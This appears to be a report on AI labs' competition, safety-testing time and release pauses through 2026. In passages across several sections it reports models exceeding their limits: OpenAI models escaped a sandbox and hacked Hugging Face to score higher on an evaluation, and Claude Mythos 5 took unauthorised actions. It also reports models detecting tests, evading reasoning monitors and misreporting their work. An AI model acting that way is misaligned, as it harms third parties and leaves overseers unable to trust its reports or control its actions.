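Companies have so far agreed only to the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed. It could still be a step towards one, because auditors already working inside the companies could later check whether everyone is keeping to an agreed pace.

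David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to protect themselves. The objection has a sound basis, because evaluations, audits and lawyers cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, and so take a bigger share of the small one's budget. A rule that slowed every developer equally would also tend to preserve the existing ranking, in which the companies asking for the rule are at the top.

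The strength of the objection depends on which developers the rules cover. If they covered only models near the frontier, smaller developers would be exempt and could catch up while the leaders waited. The longest lead since GPT-4's lasted just over three months, so a 90-day wait could use up nearly all of it. Such rules would make little sense as a way for a leader to protect itself, unless it expected to reach the threshold first and then wanted everyone behind it to stop too. Rules that covered every developer would protect the leaders more, but would also leave fewer gaps for a reckless company to exploit.

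The economists' models give conflicting results on whether having fewer competitors makes AI safer, so they don't settle whether protecting incumbents would be bad for safety. Even if fewer competitors did make AI safer, customers would probably pay higher prices, and a few companies would have more power over how the technology develops.

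## Release decisions and time for safety testing

A safety framework matters only if it changes what a developer does when a model is ready to train or release. Most of the evidence on this comes from press reports and developers' own announcements, because developers rarely publish how long outsiders had to test a model. Both sources are selective, since unhappy testers tell journalists about rushed tests and companies announce the times they waited.

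### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing a model from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people who tested OpenAI's models, as staff or for outside organisations. OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4, and testers found some worrying abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI allowed less than a week for testing o3, which it was about to release.

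If it took two months to find some of GPT-4's worrying abilities, a test of a few days could easily miss similar ones. Later testers know what earlier models could do and can reuse old tests, but those tests are least likely to catch an ability that no earlier model had.

The testers also complained of two problems that extra days would not fix. OpenAI sometimes evaluated a less advanced version of a model than the one it released, or relied on an earlier model's results.

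Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework, which included the exception for rivals' releases.

The eight people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition. TechBriefly mentions pressure from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names Google, Meta and xAI. The eight people's accounts are good evidence of how much time they had but weaker evidence of the motive, since an outside tester seldom knows why a company chose a launch date.

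Developers have released some models before publishing a safety report, or without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short document on the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the first release was experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its equivalent report, and told TechCrunch that the model wouldn't get one because it wasn't at the frontier. Neither company mentioned competition in its explanation. Both explanations depend on a label that the developer chooses, and an "experimental" model that the public can use may do as much harm as a finished one.

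The timing was better for a more important model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the company released the model, and covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab. But a report published on launch day gives other researchers no chance to object before the launch.

### Testing in 2026

In July 2026 some outside testers told Axios that they had days for testing, down from weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The two reports may cover different testers, but nothing in them suggests that testing times recovered after 2025.

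Testers also run short of compute. Several testers often share one connection to an unreleased model, and the developer caps their use of it, so they reach the cap before they finish their tests. A developer could raise the cap without moving its launch date, so tight caps suggest scarce chips or a low priority for outside testing as much as a rushed launch. If chips are scarce, the contest over capital also affects testing, because a developer that can't meet demand loses sales when it gives chips to testers.

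Good tests have also become more expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, has been asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, buying 20 flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running it.

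Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testers get little time and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. METR got much longer, 11 weeks, to study Anthropic's research speed, perhaps because that study didn't have to finish before a launch. Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies still decide what evaluators can see. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered such access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

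More testing time wouldn't solve every problem. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. According to Rodriguez, the testers said they could not judge the model's safety, but the company launched it anyway.

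OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is far more confident. It reports that in a new test based on the July breach described below, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This could mean that Astra respects limits or that it recognises this kind of test, and running the same test for another month wouldn't show which.

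### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

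On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and it slowed the release. Eleven days later it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which attributes the slowdown to the breach and the finding about Astra. OpenAI had stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time, though the headlines reported a two-week pause in training.

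| Work that OpenAI stopped | How long it stopped |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the breach until OpenAI had cleared each kind of work separately |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Many Astra training and evaluation jobs | Until OpenAI had moved each one to a more secure system |

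Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Mia Glaese, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, told TIME that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to the news site Forkast.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited group of organisations and within days to all paying users. This was 27 days after it announced the slowdown. When the slowdown was announced, Altman said that a new model was still coming soon and that the pause in training would delay later releases, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, on the Chinese business news site Yicai.

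OpenAI paused its largest planned run at a bad time commercially. Its revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had reached more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed. A company that always put competition first would probably not have paused the run then.

Some online commenters suggested that a safety pause is good marketing, or that it could become an excuse for a training run that went badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a cautious pause from a failed run, but in this case OpenAI had an obvious reason to stop because its models had broken into another company's systems.

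Competition for staff may also have encouraged the pause. Heidecke and several other people responsible for safety had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

### Limits that a government ordered

A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Two months earlier, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

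These cases don't show how much caution a developer would choose for itself, and they make other delays harder to interpret. Both companies go through an officially voluntary federal review before release, and the government hasn't published its details. When weeks pass between the end of training and a launch, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay the developer wanted, how much the review took, and how much the government insisted on.

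### A cancelled release and the model that followed

In late September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its new head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely to give up on hard tasks but didn't reliably stay within users' limits or tell them accurately what it had done.

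This is the clearest public case of test results stopping a release. OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month. This hurt the company less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had just taken first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index and customers could keep using it.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

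The first of these weaknesses resembles one of the reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1. The problem may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have accepted in November what it had refused in September. The reports of the cancellation don't identify the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 did badly on, so outsiders can't compare the models on them. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the regressions.

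### Anthropic's delays

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. After nearly a week, the team decided that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Bloomberg's account as retold in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei called the decision "painful" because of the market pressure. The episode shows that Anthropic could absorb a week's delay under that pressure, but not what it would have done if the tests had needed three months.

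A longer wait came in 2026. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). The Epoch Capabilities Index ranks OpenAI first until June, but it covers only models that outsiders can test. If Amodei is right, Anthropic was ahead internally and gave up much of that lead by waiting, as a leader does in *Racing to the Precipice*, but nobody outside the company can check how large the lead was.

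Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks during the summer, after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute and a second incident came to light. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. In mid-August Anthropic said publicly that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI announced its pause days later, and Anthropic disclosed its own about two weeks after that.

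The two pauses resemble the copying in the race experiment, but similar accidents could also explain them. Both companies had suffered security incidents in July, and Anthropic's pause probably began before OpenAI announced anything. Copying may still have affected whether Anthropic told the public about its pause. Nolan writes that the two companies seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers would leave.

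### The November measures

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic is also holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is trialling a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait doesn't apply to work on alignment, security and safety.

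Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of the longest lead any released model has had since GPT-4's. But the measures did Anthropic little harm in the short run, because customers already had new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. The 14-day wait does even less, since researchers can keep using the previous model during it.

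Tech Trenches, a sceptical newsletter, points out that only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start pretraining and when it will consider its safeguards ready. It also notes that the October prospectus already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", which the company attributed to the need to protect its model weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay the run. The 14-day rule is harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

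Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is some evidence against the idea that shareholders punish every delay. It is weak evidence of how they would react to a delay that would let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

The six-week delay may also do little for everyone else. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length.

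The group's definition of pacing helps to explain the gap. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, pacing means moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed anywhere in a jurisdiction. One company's delay counts by that definition only if it changes the date at which the first developer gets there. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, and its smaller experiments, which continue during the delay, let it make up four fifths of the lost time. The expected postponement would then be

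42 days × 1/3 × 1/5 = 2.8 days

These fractions are illustrative, and the forecasters may have used quite different inputs. The estimate also measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a flaw that would have let somebody steal its next model, the benefit could be worth much more than three days. One developer's restraint looks more promising in Gan's model, but there the developer cuts its research almost to nothing for the whole period.

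### Whether competition shortened the tests

The strongest pattern in these cases is that the longest waits came when a developer had a clear lead.

| Decision | Time | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 | 6 months | About to lead for a year |
| Anthropic delays Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Under a week | About a point behind OpenAI |
| OpenAI tests o3, April 2025 | Under a week for some testers | Had just lost a three-month lead |
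| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | 4 months | Several months ahead, according to Amodei |
| OpenAI slows the release of Astra, August 2026 | 27 days | Roughly level with Anthropic |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Roughly level with OpenAI |

This is what the one-shot models predict, but it is weak evidence. The rows measure different things, from a tester's access to the start of a training run, and they include only decisions that reached the press. GPT-4's six months came before OpenAI had either a large business to protect or a rival close behind, so the effects of the two can't be separated. OpenAI's August pause shows that a developer can stop work even without a lead over its rivals if something frightening has just happened.

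Faster tests could explain some of the change. A program can ask a model thousands of questions in hours, and a developer can reuse tests it built for an earlier model. But the testers who spoke to Axios were hitting usage caps and struggling to pay for harder tests, so they still needed time despite automation. Automated tests also don't replace the months of open-ended probing that revealed some of GPT-4's abilities.

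Testers need to examine the change in a model's abilities, and the change from o1 to o3 wasn't small. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, DeepSeek passed o1's score in September 2025 but needed another seven months to pass o3's. Developers could also argue that each new model is now a smaller step and needs less testing, but that argument doesn't fit o3 well.

Frequent releases also make long tests impractical. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, planned GPT-6.1 for October and had released GPT-6.2 by mid-November. If each had been tested for six months, all three would have been in testing at once. Developers release so often partly because customers move quickly to the newest model, so competition could shorten tests even if no manager decides to cut one in response to a rival.

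Better data on timing would help show whether competition shortens safety testing. Suppose a developer published how long outside testers had the final version of each of eight models before release, and four of the launches came soon after a rival's. If those four had the shortest tests, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to choose four releases out of eight. With six releases split evenly, it would be 1 in 20. A few years of records from one company could therefore reveal a strong pattern, though this comparison could miss cases in which the developer hurried because it expected a rival to launch soon.

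Internal documents could settle whether competition shortened testing for a particular release. A message ordering an earlier launch because a rival was about to release something, followed by a shorter test, would be close to proof. A planning document that had set the date months earlier would be evidence against competition as the immediate cause, even if testers felt rushed. So far the public has testers' accounts of o3 and Amodei's description of the pressure in February 2025, but no such document.
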